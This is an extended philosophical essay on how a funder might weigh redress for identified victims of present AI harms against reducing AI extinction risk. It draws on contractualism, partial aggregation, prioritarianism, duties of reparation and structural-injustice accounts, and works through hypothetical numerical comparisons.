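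Prioritarians can also favour Alice, though only slightly. In a chapter of Daniels's collection, Matthew Adler shows that an ex ante prioritarian prefers to help people who face concentrated risks, while an ex post prioritarian does not. Suppose everyone in the tablets case will have a lifetime wellbeing of 70 if they survive and 40 if they die. With ln *w* as the weighting function, an ex ante prioritarian values saving Alice at 0.56 and treating the five others at 0.45, so her life counts 1.25 times as much. Spreading the risk of one death over more people raises this ratio, but never above 1.31. With −1/*w*, it never passes 1.75. A funder who wants concentration to matter more needs to compare claims as contractualists do, or give larger claims extra weight for their size.

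### What a policy of rescue costs

The tablet and vaccine examples keep the number of deaths equal, but real choices seldom do, because preventing accidents is often cheaper than rescuing people from them. A region of a million people might have to spend its yearly safety budget either on rescuing one trapped person or on precautions that prevent three deaths. Over 50 years, rescue would save 50 people and prevention would save 150, so a policy of rescue would lead to 100 more deaths and raise each resident's chance of dying by about 1 in 10,000. Before anyone was trapped, every resident, including those who later needed rescuing, would have had reason to prefer prevention.

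Caspar Hare generally supports this way of thinking in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), arguing that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. But this argument does not settle the trapped person's claim. Frick considers a lottery that selects people for fatal medical experiments. If the research would save enough lives, the lottery might be in everyone's interest beforehand, but researchers would eventually have to force a particular person to take part. Frick therefore requires an act to be justifiable to each person at every stage, given the information available at that stage, so it is not enough to tell a trapped miner that the rule was once in the miner's interest.

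Requiring justifiability to each person seems to commit us to saving one trapped miner even if the money would prevent many more deaths later. Frick avoids this conclusion by treating such justifiability as one moral consideration that others, including the total good done, can outweigh. This is sensible, but a funder still has to decide how much it should matter that a risk is concentrated on particular people.

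Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) concerns people who are statistical in a stronger sense. A new speed limit changes the timing of thousands of journeys, so although fewer people die, there may be no fact about which drivers would have died without it. If only a definite beneficiary could give us a reason to act, we would have little reason to introduce the speed limit. The same view implies that releasing a poisonous gas is less wrong if chance gusts of wind decide who breathes it, which is hard to believe. The lack of a definite victim therefore weakens a claim at most, and extinction would have definite victims because everyone would die.

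### Being named, concentrated, present and certain

The word "identified" can cover four features: others know the victim by name, the risk is concentrated on that person, the harm is happening now, and the harm is certain. People confuse these features because a typical victim of a present AI harm has all four, but in other cases a victim has only some of them.

| Person | Known by name | Risk concentrated | Harm happening now | Harm certain |
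|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly penalised, and an audit has found the error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly penalised, but nobody has found the error | No | In fact, but not on the evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Named claimant whom a known fault will penalise next year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anyone alive, facing extinction risk | Yes | No | No | No |

Knowing victims' names is useful in practice because they can then receive payments and say what they need. But none of the arguments above gives a name value in itself. Frick is concerned for the children whom vaccine 3 would fail because each faces certain death, and a doctor who knew them only by number would have the same reason to protect them. Likewise, appearing in a photograph on a campaign website does not strengthen a victim's claim.

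Ex ante arguments support giving priority to concentrated benefits. Someone who can gain ten points for certain has a stronger claim than someone with a 1 in 100 chance of gaining ten.

The date of a harm matters less than it seems to. Someone who will lose their income next year has as strong a claim to help as someone who will lose it today, provided we can prevent both losses. Urgency, which Lazar and colleagues emphasised in their reply to the 2023 statement, can determine which harm we should address first without determining which matters more. If next month would be too late to help one group but not the other, we should start with the first. This sometimes favours present victims, such as a family about to lose its home. But when the harm is past and the remedy is money, a delay may hurt the victims less than it would set back an effort to influence AI systems that companies are about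 to build.

Multiplying the gain from option X by *d* already accounts for certainty. Some funders might still prefer a certain small success to a tiny chance of an enormous one, because they want to be sure of achieving something. But that preference is about the funder's own record, and the victims' claims do not support it.

### Victims whom nobody has found

Many people harmed by automated decisions are statistical victims until someone identifies them. A rejected job applicant rarely learns how software scored the application, and a family that loses a benefit may assume the rules have changed. Suppose a system has wrongly penalised 1,000 of its 100,000 claimants, and nobody knows which. If redress is worth ten points to each victim, the average claimant can expect to gain 0.1 points from a scheme that finds and compensates them all. Once an audit has identified the victims, each of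 them can expect to gain ten points and the other claimants nothing. The total expected gain is 10,000 points either way, but the strongest individual claim is 100 times as large after the audit.

The envelope problem recurs here, with practical consequences. A funder who gave much more weight to identified victims would readily pay to compensate people on an existing list, but would be reluctant to pay for the audit needed to draw one up. The people on existing lists are often those who found a lawyer or a journalist, so the rule could leave out victims with the least money and the worst command of the language. That gives anyone who wants to help people injured by AI a reason to be wary of it. The funder could avoid this problem by judging how concentrated a harm is by the facts instead of the evidence, since undiscovered victims have in fact suffered the whole harm. But if something in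 the children's bodies already determines for whom vaccine 2 will fail, those children are also doomed in fact, and Frick's distinction between vaccines 2 and 3 would disappear.

### Known people who share a risk

With most statistical victims, we know that some people will suffer but not who they are, whereas extinction might not happen but its victims would be everyone now alive. Each of them is a particular person, and most are listed by name in some register. If being a particular person earned extra weight, all 8 billion would earn it, including the 1,000 whom option P helps.

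Extinction risk, however, is shared by everyone alive. Suppose each person would lose 30 points in an extinction, and option X cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000. Each person then gains 30 × 1/1,000 = 0.03 points in expectation. Redress gives each of its beneficiaries ten points, so each of them has a claim about 333 times as strong as that of a person who gains only from option X.

Some ex post arguments against discounting harms to other statistical victims do not apply to extinction risk. One reason for not discounting the deaths from vaccine 2 is that some children are virtually certain to die. Nobody is certain to die because a funder leaves extinction risk slightly higher, so a theory that discounts a harm only by the chance that somebody will suffer it still multiplies the losses from extinction by 1 in 1,000.

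If the funder nonetheless adds up everyone's expected gains, option X is worth 240 million points and option P is worth 10,000. For the options to tie, each point for the 1,000 victims would need about 24,000 times the normal weight. A funder who used that weight would rather give ten points to one known victim than ten points each to 23,000 other people. For a cut in extinction risk of 1 in a million, the required weight is 24, which some people might accept. A weight of two, which seems modest, raises the break-even reduction from 1 in 24 million to 1 in 12 million.

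A fixed weight for known victims is a crude way to express the value of concentration, because it does not depend on how thinly the competing benefit is spread. To make concentration matter more smoothly, suppose that an expected gain of *s* points counts as *s*^*k*. When *k* is 1, concentration has no importance of its own, and the larger *k* is, the more it matters. The break-even reduction satisfies

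1,000 × 10^*k* = 8 billion × (30*d*)^*k*.

With *k* = 1.5, it is 1 in 120,000, and with *k* = 2, about 1 in 8,500. These changes are much larger than those from the prioritarian weights, so a strong enough concern for concentration could reverse the ranking for many plausible grants.

The same formula applies to ordinary safety policy, where we can test whether we accept its results. With *k* = 1.5, saving one person from certain death counts for as much as removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from each of a million people, although the second would save 100 lives on average. With *k* = 2, saving that one person counts for as much as preventing 10,000 statistical deaths by removing risks of the same size. Option P would tie with a cut of 1 in 1,000 in extinction risk only if *k* were about 2.7. At that level, the formula implies that we should save one known person rather than remove a 1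 in 10,000 risk of death from everyone on Earth, even though about 800,000 people would die as a result.

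## Deciding whether many small claims can be added up

A funder can put concentrated claims first without a special formula. Some philosophers deny that different people's claims can be added up at all, and others allow it only when each claim is fairly strong. If either group is right, the tiny gain that option X offers each of 8 billion people may carry no weight against the ten points that option P offers each of 1,000. The break-even reduction in extinction risk could then rise from 1 in 24 million to 1 in 3.

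### Taurek's drug and Scanlon's technician

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, because five deaths seem worse than one. Taurek asks, "Worse for whom?" He argues that David's death is worse for David and the deaths of the five are worse for each of them, but none of the five loses more because four others die too. Nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

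Taurek also argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone, so another owner may take David's side and give it to him. By the same reasoning, Taurek accepts that we may save one person's arm instead of another person's life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from what the arm's owner may do to what the rest of us may do. That step is weak. We let people favour their own bodies because those bodies are theirs, and a bystander doesn't have that reason. Cohen points out in *Don't Count on Taurek* that even many philosophers who reject consequentialism think we ought to save the five.

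T. M. Scanlon's best-known case is easier to accept. Jones, a technician, has touched live wires in the equipment that is broadcasting the World Cup final, and is in severe pain. We can free him only by cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. Most people think we should, however many millions are watching. In Scanlon's contractualism, each viewer may object only on their own behalf, and missing ten minutes of football is a weak objection compared with Jones's. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and a collaborator, applies this theory to charity and notes that Scanlon still lets numbers count when claims are equal. If we could save either one person or two, and simply saved the one, the second person in the pair could complain that we had acted as if they were not there.

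Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives two more general reasons for refusing to add up the viewers' complaints. The first is the separateness of persons, which John Rawls and Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. No one experiences the sum of the viewers' annoyance, so no one could have a single huge complaint. The second is that weighing trivial losses against Jones's agony seems disrespectful to Jones. A defender of aggregation can answer that the sum can matter even if no one experiences it, because if each viewer's annoyance matters a little, it may still matter when another viewer is annoyed too. This answers the point about separateness, but most people still want to free Jones.

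### Claims strong enough to count

If we never added up unequal claims, we would have to save one person from death rather than any number from paraplegia, which many people find as hard to accept as leaving Jones on the wires. Partial aggregation avoids both results. On this view, we may add up claims only if each is strong enough to be relevant next to the strongest competing claim. Alex Voorhoeve gave the view a precise form in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), under the name Aggregate Relevant Claims:

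1. Judge the strength of each person's claim. It is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would be without help.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and set aside those that are too weak by comparison.
3. Add up the remaining claims according to their strength, and choose the option with the larger total.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) offers a test for the second step. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it would be permitted to avoid their own harm rather than save a stranger from the greater one. Someone may spend their own money on preventing their paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, but may not do the same to prevent a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches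 can. Like Taurek, Voorhoeve relies on our permission to favour ourselves, but uses it only to decide which claims to count.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could, 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative even of philosophers. The questions also concerned harms that were certain to occur, so we cannot infer from the answers whether people would set aside a small risk of death as they set aside a headache.

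It is hard to say when a small claim stops being relevant to a larger one. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post suggests starting with the pleasure of an ice cream and the loss of one second of life. The ice cream seems relevant to that loss, and if it is relevant to losing some number of seconds, one more second should hardly change that. Repeating this step makes the ice cream relevant to the loss of a whole lifetime. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to draw a line somewhere, perhaps where the lost time would defeat an important aim such as getting married, but wherever the line falls, two almost identical claims will be treated very differently.

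### Ten patients or 100 million small risks

Curran applies these views to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can fund either a medical treatment or AI security research. The treatment would almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. The research would benefit a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, by halving that risk. Each person's risk would fall by 1 in 2 million, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

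Ex ante, each citizen's chance of survival would rise by 1 in 2 million, while each patient would go from certain death to almost certain survival. If we compare claims one pair at a time, every patient's claim is far stronger than any citizen's, so Arthur must save the ten patients.

Someone who accepts partial aggregation could favour the research only if a tiny risk of death were relevant to near-certain death. Curran uses a version of Voorhoeve's test to argue that it is not. In the example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, he runs a very small risk of being killed by a car. Most people think he must cross anyway. People in Harry's position are not entitled to insist on avoiding so small a risk, and Curran concludes that Arthur should set aside the citizens' claims as he would headaches.

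On the ex post view, the research would take priority if 50 people would die without it, because each would have as strong a claim as a patient and 50 such claims would outweigh ten. But no possible outcome contains 50 deaths, since the catastrophe would kill 100 million people if it happened and nobody if it did not. Curran therefore considers all 100 million possible deaths and weights each by how much the research changes its probability. This leaves each citizen's claim at one two-millionth of its full strength, the same as before, so each patient's claim is again stronger than any citizen's when claims are compared one pair at a time.

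Partial aggregation makes no difference here either. Nobody may let another person die to avoid a 1 in 2 million chance of dying themselves, so the discounted claims fail the test. Arthur also could not tell the ten patients that they had to die so that others would live, because almost certainly nobody would have died of the catastrophe anyway.

If each citizen faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, so the ex post view would instead favour the research. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, illustrates the contrast with two cases. We can cut the chance that a ship sinks with all 1,000 people on board by 1 in 1,000, or we can give 1,000 sick people a medicine that cuts each one's separate chance of dying by the same amount. Each action saves one life in expectation, but the chance of saving anyone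 is 1 in 1,000 for the ship and over 60% for the medicine. Someone who cares about meeting strong claims and not about totals therefore has a reason to choose the medicine.

Changing the order of the steps might rescue the case for research. Claims to avoid death are relevant to one another, so Arthur could first add up all 100 million claims and then discount the total for improbability, which would leave the equivalent of 50 deaths against ten. Curran objects that this order would make us absurdly cautious in other decisions. Suppose a new flight path would shorten many journeys but expose an island's one inhabitant to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If we compared the saved time with the death before considering how unlikely the death was, we could never allow the flights.

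That example weighs convenience against death, whereas Arthur's case involves deaths on both sides. Someone could accept the flight path and still hold that risks of death are always relevant to one another, however small. Harry's case counts against this, but it involves only one person taking a small risk. Suppose a million people each had to take a 1 in 500,000 risk to save one child. On average, two of them would die, and it is much less clear that we should ask them to take that risk.

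### Objections to the ex ante and ex post versions

The trapped miner illustrates the main objection to the ex ante version, and a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post gives a starker case. We could either save one known person for certain or save a million people who will be chosen at random from a huge population. If the population is 8 billion, each person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the million, so a strict ex ante view implies that we should save the one, which hardly anyone would do.

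Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, adopts Frick's answer that the strongest claim is only one consideration among several, and accepts that it need not win if the other option has overwhelmingly greater expected value. Fischer replies to a commenter that every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, so we should consult several theories and look for actions that most of them support.

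Frick's answer makes the ex ante view more believable but weakens the case for option P. If option X cut extinction risk by 1 in 1,000, its 24,000-fold advantage in total points would surely be overwhelming. With a cut of 1 in a million, the advantage is only 24-fold, so a funder could more reasonably put redress first.

The ex post version can require something that is against everyone's interests beforehand. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a disease that will kill exactly one unknown person out of a million. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone who takes it nauseous. Each person would rather run the tiny risk than feel sick. The ex post version still requires us to give out the pills, although no one has reason to want one, because one complaint of death outweighs each complaint of nausea. A defender can reply that someone will die without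 the pills and has more at stake than anybody else, but it is awkward to impose a treatment for people's own sake when all of them would sensibly refuse it.

### What this means for the far future

Heikkinen, Curran and Moreno argue against longtermism, though Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people have claims just as we do. Heikkinen focuses on strong longtermism, the version that Greaves and MacAskill defend. Two examples show how it conflicts with rejecting full aggregation. Lisa has $1 million that she must spend on medical treatment. She can save one life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over several centuries. Sarah can give $1 million in cash to about a thousand very poor households, or give it to an AI research institute that has a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Strong longtermists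 should choose the foundation and the institute. People who reject full aggregation should save the life and, on the ex ante view that Heikkinen favours, give the cash to the households.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral constraints give way when enough is at stake. For example, we may lie to a murderer to save ten people. Heikkinen replies that we find this convincing because each of the ten has far more to lose than the murderer does. The total benefit of preventing every broken fingernail in the history of the universe might also be enormous, but few people would let someone die for it. How the stakes are divided among people therefore matters as well as their total size.

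Greaves and MacAskill also point out that voting, or fighting in the Second World War, can be a duty even though it brings only a tiny expected benefit to any other person. Heikkinen answers that small benefits still matter when nothing weightier competes with them, so we should vote, but not if it means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station.

Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue for full aggregation instead of accommodating its critics, because nearly all longtermist projects offer either small benefits or small chances of benefit. Projects to prevent extinction may offer only a small chance of a small benefit. Heikkinen thinks that being brought into existence, even if it is a benefit, is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, and any one project is unlikely to prevent extinction.

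Moreno defends a view close to Taurek's but adds that stronger claims come first. Moreno grants that there is a reason to favour the far future, since if most people who will ever live are not yet born, the worst-off person and the person who could gain most are probably among them, but argues that our chance of helping them is so small that their claims are weaker than those of people nearer to us in time. Moreno concludes that we should focus on the near to medium term, which could include the next few centuries, when many people will have very strong claims and we still have a fair chance of helping them. Work on extinction risk can qualify if it is likely enough to succeed. This view gives a reason to rank near-term problems above far-future ones, but not necessarily to rank present AI harms above an extinction that could happen within decades.

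### The funder's choice, one person at a time

An extinction within decades would kill people who are already alive, so the funder can compare their claims directly with those of the people who would receive redress. If we compare claims one pair at a time, option P comes first unless each living person's expected gain from option X, which is 30*d* points where *d* is the cut in extinction risk, exceeds the ten points each victim gains from redress. Option X therefore needs a *d* above one third. Someone who puts the total risk at 25% would have to choose redress for 1,000 people even if option X would eliminate the risk.

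With partial aggregation, the result depends on how strong a claim must be to count. Suppose it must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Each person's gain from option X then counts only if it is at least one point, which requires a cut in risk of about 3.3 percentage points. With a cut of that size, the funder adds up 8 billion claims of one point each, and option X wins by 8 billion points to 10,000. If the cut is slightly smaller, the funder ignores all 8 billion claims.

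| Weakest claim that counts, as a share of the strongest competing claim | Cut in extinction risk above which option X wins |
|---|---|
| No adding up | 33 percentage points |
| One half | 17 percentage points |
| One tenth | 3.3 percentage points |
| One hundredth | 0.33 percentage points |
| One thousandth | 0.033 percentage points |
| Every claim counts | 1 in 24 million |

To get back to 1 in 24 million, the funder would have to count claims that are only one 8-millionth as strong as a claim to redress.

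These figures treat a point as equally important whoever gains it, but Voorhoeve also treats a person's claim as stronger if they would otherwise be badly off. With ln *w* as the weighting function and outcomes judged ex post, the turning points rise from 33 to 72 percentage points if claims are not added up, and from 3.3 to 7.2 if claims a tenth as strong count. If a quarter of the world's people are children who would each lose 60 points, their claims are twice as strong as the adults', and the turning points without weights fall to 17 and 1.7 percentage points.

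Because extinction would kill everyone together, the ex post view leads to the same comparison between 10 and 30*d*. Suppose instead that option X protected 8 billion people from separate dangers, cutting each person's risk by only 1 in a billion. It would save about eight people, and would have over a 99.9% chance of saving at least one. Each of the eight would gain 30 points, so X would win a pairwise comparison ex post, although its total would be only 240 points against 10,000. The turning point is therefore one third if the deaths come together, but less than 1 in a billion if they come separately. Curran does not find this strange, because expected totals matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen. Critics will think that a person's claim to protection should not depend so heavily on whether other people would die at the same time.

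Pairwise comparison can also count against option P. Suppose the funder could instead pay for an operation that would add 30 points to one patient's life. That patient has a stronger claim than any one of the 1,000 wronged people, so the funder would have to leave all 1,000 without redress. A funder who thinks this too harsh needs partial aggregation, which would let ten-point claims add up against a 30-point claim.

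The operation causes a different difficulty for partial aggregation. Suppose option X would cut extinction risk by 4 percentage points. Each person then gains 1.2 points, which is more than a tenth of the strongest competing claim, 10, and option X beats option P. When the operation becomes available, the strongest competing claim rises to 30, and 1.2 points is too small to count. The 1,000 claims to redress still count, and together they outweigh the patient's. The funder therefore switches from option X to option P because of an operation it will not pay for. Voorhoeve defends the rule against the charge that it makes priorities depend implausibly on which alternatives are available. One possible defence is that it is natural for a person's right to press a claim to depend on who else needs help. That is reasonable when we decide whom to rescue in an emergency, but it is an odd way for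 a foundation to set its budget.

### One grant or a whole policy

The case for the ten patients depends on each act reducing the risk only slightly, and this reasoning leads to problems well beyond AI. In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million people. A government can either fund an engineering project that removes the danger or spend the money on saving Donald, who has a fatal illness. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but no single resident gains much, and the residents would all die together or not at all. If we reject aggregation, we seem to have to save Donald, which Curran admits is very hard to accept.

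Curran's first reply is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention. One lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but someone with tickets in enough different lotteries will probably win at least one. Likewise, a government that protects many places from floods, earthquakes and eruptions will almost certainly save somebody, even if most of its projects turn out to be unnecessary. If the programme has only a 70% chance of saving lives, pairwise comparison still favours Donald, but partial aggregation can favour the programme.

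The other reply concerns why the chances are small. Earthquake-resistant buildings work when an earthquake comes, and over a long enough period one probably will. Curran thinks work on far-future catastrophes is different, because we have little power over events so far ahead, and a programme would need an impractical number of projects to be likely to save anyone.

Both doubts about catastrophe work are factual, and both are weaker when the danger is close. Suppose that 1,000 foundations each have one grant to give, and that each grant would cut extinction risk from AI by 1 in 20,000. A single grant would give each living person 0.0015 points in expectation, which is far too little to count beside the ten points that redress gives each person it helps. Each foundation therefore pays for redress, and together they help a million people. If they decided together, the same money could cut the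 risk by 5 percentage points and give each living person 1.5 points, which is enough to count if the limit is a tenth of the larger claim. Cutting the risk would then win by 12 billion points to 10 million. Pooling money to cut the risk strengthens each person's claim, while pooling money for redress only increases the number of people helped.

Someone who adds up all claims gets the same answer for one grant as for a thousand, because the total from option X is 1,200 times the total from option P in both cases. People who accept partial aggregation have to decide which comparison to make. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill mainly consider how a society should spend its resources, and a legislature that can choose the whole policy should judge it as a whole. A single foundation controls only its own grant, and can say that it is responsible for the difference that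 grant makes.

The foundation's answer has an unwelcome result if everyone gives it. Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities post objects that if everyone followed contractualism, nobody would work on climate change or preventing war between great powers, since one person's work makes so little difference. Fischer replies that we should judge what we owe people relative to the alternatives, and that starving children may have stronger claims than people climate change might harm. That reply may justify spending less on climate change, but it does not explain why the ranking should change when a thousand foundations merge into one.

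Judging whole policies also has a drawback, which Curran calls piggybacking. If a programme is justified as a whole, someone can add a project that achieves nothing, and the enlarged programme will still pass as long as the addition does not displace anything more important. Asking how much each project contributes would address this, but it means judging each project alone again, and the contribution of any one of the thousand grants is 1 in 20,000.

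Even a whole policy may achieve too little. Shulman and Thornley's proposed $400 billion programme might cut the risk of global catastrophe by half a percentage point. An equal cut in extinction risk would give each living person 0.15 points, or one 67th of a claim to redress. If claims must be at least a tenth as strong as that claim to count, a policy would have to cut extinction risk by 3.3 percentage points. That is impossible if AI has only a 3% chance of causing extinction. If the chance is 25%, removing about an eighth of the risk would fall just short, and removing a seventh would be enough. Rethink Priorities accepts that, even for a contractualist, work on AI would clearly beat work on global poverty if the risk to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it by enough. It doubts that most people's estimates meet both conditions, and mentions a common assumption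 that efforts to reduce extinction risk might cut it by 1 in 10,000.

### Small harms to many people now

Refusing to add up small claims also excludes many present AI harms. Suppose that pricing software overcharges 50 million tenants and lowers each tenant's lifetime well-being by 0.1 points. The total loss is 5 million points, 500 times the benefit of option P, but each tenant's loss is only a hundredth as large as a claim to redress. If claims must be at least a tenth as strong as that one to count, the funder should ignore all the tenants. Mass surveillance and a weaker press may also harm almost everyone slightly. The argument for putting a wrongly accused parent ahead of extinction risk is therefore also an argument for putting that parent ahead of these harms.

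Severe but rare present harms again raise the question of whether to assess claims ex ante or ex post. A rule against arresting people on a facial-recognition match alone might spare 20 people out of 200 million a wrongful arrest. If each arrest would cost ten points of well-being, the rule gives each person one millionth of a point in expectation, which on the ex ante view is negligible beside any claim to redress. Another commenter raises a similar objection to Rethink Priorities' own conclusion, using anti-malaria nets. Each net has only a small chance of saving the person who sleeps under it, so a strict contractualist should apparently pay to save one identified patient instead. Fischer replies that small chances of avoiding death might be relevant to larger ones, or that donors could use contractualism only to choose among the options they already take seriously. But if small chances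 of avoiding death can add up against large ones, the chances that option X gives to 8 billion people may add up as well.

The case for the rule on arrests is stronger on the ex post view. Wrongful arrests happen to different people at different times, so we can be almost certain that the rule will spare somebody, and that person has a full ten-point claim. We can't be almost certain that work to prevent extinction will save anyone if it has only a small chance of success. Someone who rejects aggregation and wants to protect the future victims of present AI systems, as well as those already on a list, therefore has good reason to judge ex post. But they must then accept Curran's verdict on the nausea pill.

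## Working out who owes redress for injustice already done

None of the calculations so far depends on why the 1,000 people whom option P helps are badly off. If a flood rather than a benefits system had ruined them, the priority weights and the limits on adding up claims would give the same results. People who believe in redress think the cause changes who owes what.

### Duties to help and duties to repair

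Anyone able to help has a duty to do so, usually with some choice about whom to help and how much, whereas the duty to stop or repair a wrong falls on whoever committed it, and particular people can demand that they do so. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross listed the duty to make up for one's own wrongful acts (reparation) separately from the duty to do good for others (beneficence). Suppose a careless builder knocks down a neighbour's wall and offers to send the price of a new one to a children's hospital. The hospital may need the money far more, but the neighbour can refuse, because only the neighbour may give that money away.

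If a duty to repair lapsed whenever the money could do more good elsewhere, it would also hardly ever bind anyone. In the funder's choice, work on extinction risk does more good than redress for 1,000 people if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 24 million. A tax authority that could use this excuse could invent debts and keep the money, as long as it spent it well. Utilitarians can accept much of this argument, because officials take more care if they know they will have to pay for their mistakes. But this reason doesn't apply when nobody would ever learn of the wrong, and believers in redress think the duty remains even then.

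Stopping a wrong and repairing it are separate tasks. Removing nationality from a fraud-detection system protects future applicants, but families already wrongly accused remain in debt. If officials compensate those families without changing the system, they can still wrongly accuse others. Stopping the wrong normally comes first, because every month of delay adds victims.

### When no single wrongdoer can be found

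Responsibility for redress is easiest to assign when one body made one decision. It is harder with data workers, who are at the end of a chain of contractors, each of which can blame the next. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for cases like this, with the clothing industry as her main example. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner who pays too little can say, often truthfully, that paying more would lose the order.

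Young calls an injustice structural when many people's actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or abundant resources. Nobody need intend this, and most of the people who contribute are following accepted rules. Young contrasts two models of responsibility for such harms:

| | Liability | Social connection |
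|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, as distinct from everyone else | Everyone whose actions help to sustain the process |
| Background conditions | Acceptable, with the wrong as a departure from them | Possibly unjust themselves |
| Main concern | The past harm | Changing what happens next |
| How people hold the responsibility | Each wrongdoer alone | Shared among all who take part |
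| What it requires | Punishment or compensation | Joining with others to change the process |

A manager who hires thugs to beat workers is still liable for that crime, but convicting the manager does not absolve the retailer or its customers of responsibility for conditions common throughout the industry. Young sees no point in demanding compensation from the retailer and each customer in proportion to their contribution, because nobody can trace the contributions and the process that produces these conditions is still going on.

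On this account, data workers have a claim on AI developers and their customers, even if those developers and customers never signed a contract with them. The workers can demand help in changing the terms on which the industry buys labour, but they cannot use this claim to demand a specific sum from any specific party, so it supports reform better than redress.

It also says little about priorities. Young admits that we take part in too many unjust processes to work against all of them, and later proposed considering each participant's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) finds these criteria too vague and notes that they can conflict. Fossil-fuel exporters, for example, have great power over climate change but no financial interest in stopping it. Beck also rejects the sharp line between political responsibility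 and blame. This seems right, since an executive who could raise pay along the whole supply chain but declines to can fairly be blamed.

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it, and describes Young's version of the duty as discretionary. If people may choose which structural injustice to work against, they do not fail in the duty by choosing one unrelated to AI. Bziuk (2025), in *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?*, applies Young's account to the oil company Shell and suggests giving courts a role, which could perhaps make the duty more definite.

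### What the justice critics argue

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, writing that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

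Their argument is partly about who must answer for the harm. If people and companies cause it, someone can demand that they stop and pay, but a warning about what AI itself may do one day doesn't identify anyone who owes redress. Gebru and Émile Torres later argued, according to DAIR's summary of their paper, that the movement to build human-level AI is rooted in eugenics and uses the language of safety to evade accountability. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. Neither the claim about eugenics nor the reply settles what a company owes the people it has injured.

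In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane argues for a relational ethics that begins with "awareness and acknowledgement of historical injustices" and puts the needs of the most affected people first. Birhane and Cummins (2019) had already observed in *Algorithmic Injustices* that automated decisions do most harm to people who are already vulnerable, and that most proposed remedies are technical and do not put those people at the centre. On this approach, removing bias from a data set would be only part of the remedy, because it leaves in place both the earlier decisions and the inequality that biased the data. Birhane and Cummins were not writing about extinction, but anyone who starts from their position will want to hear from the wrongly accused families before deciding that their claims can wait.

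In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, the philosopher Alice Crary writes that people in anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements are protesting against "structural obstacles to flourishing and the absence of reparations". She argues that nobody can recognise such wrongs from the detached standpoint that longtermists use to calculate well-being and set priorities, because understanding these wrongs requires knowing their history. Some effective altruists, whose movement gave rise to longtermism, reply that nothing in principle prevents them from evaluating social movements or using qualitative evidence. Crary answers that their method does prevent it, because it leaves out the just and unjust relationships that help to make an act right or wrong.

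This criticism applies to the funder's choice as we have set it up, because the figures 20 and 30 do not reflect any wrong done to the 1,000 people. A funder could give extra weight to points that repair an injustice, though Crary might well reply that redress owed to someone is not just an especially valuable kind of benefit.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the falling sky* that longtermism can be used to justify sacrificing the rights of people now alive to prevent a predicted extinction. MacAskill has compared longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, many of whom worked for changes they did not live to see. Jecker and colleagues reply that those campaigners were fighting injustices of their own time, while people who never exist because AI has ended humanity are "not wronged by never having existed". This is a good reply about future people, but it does not address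 the 8 billion living people whom AI would kill.

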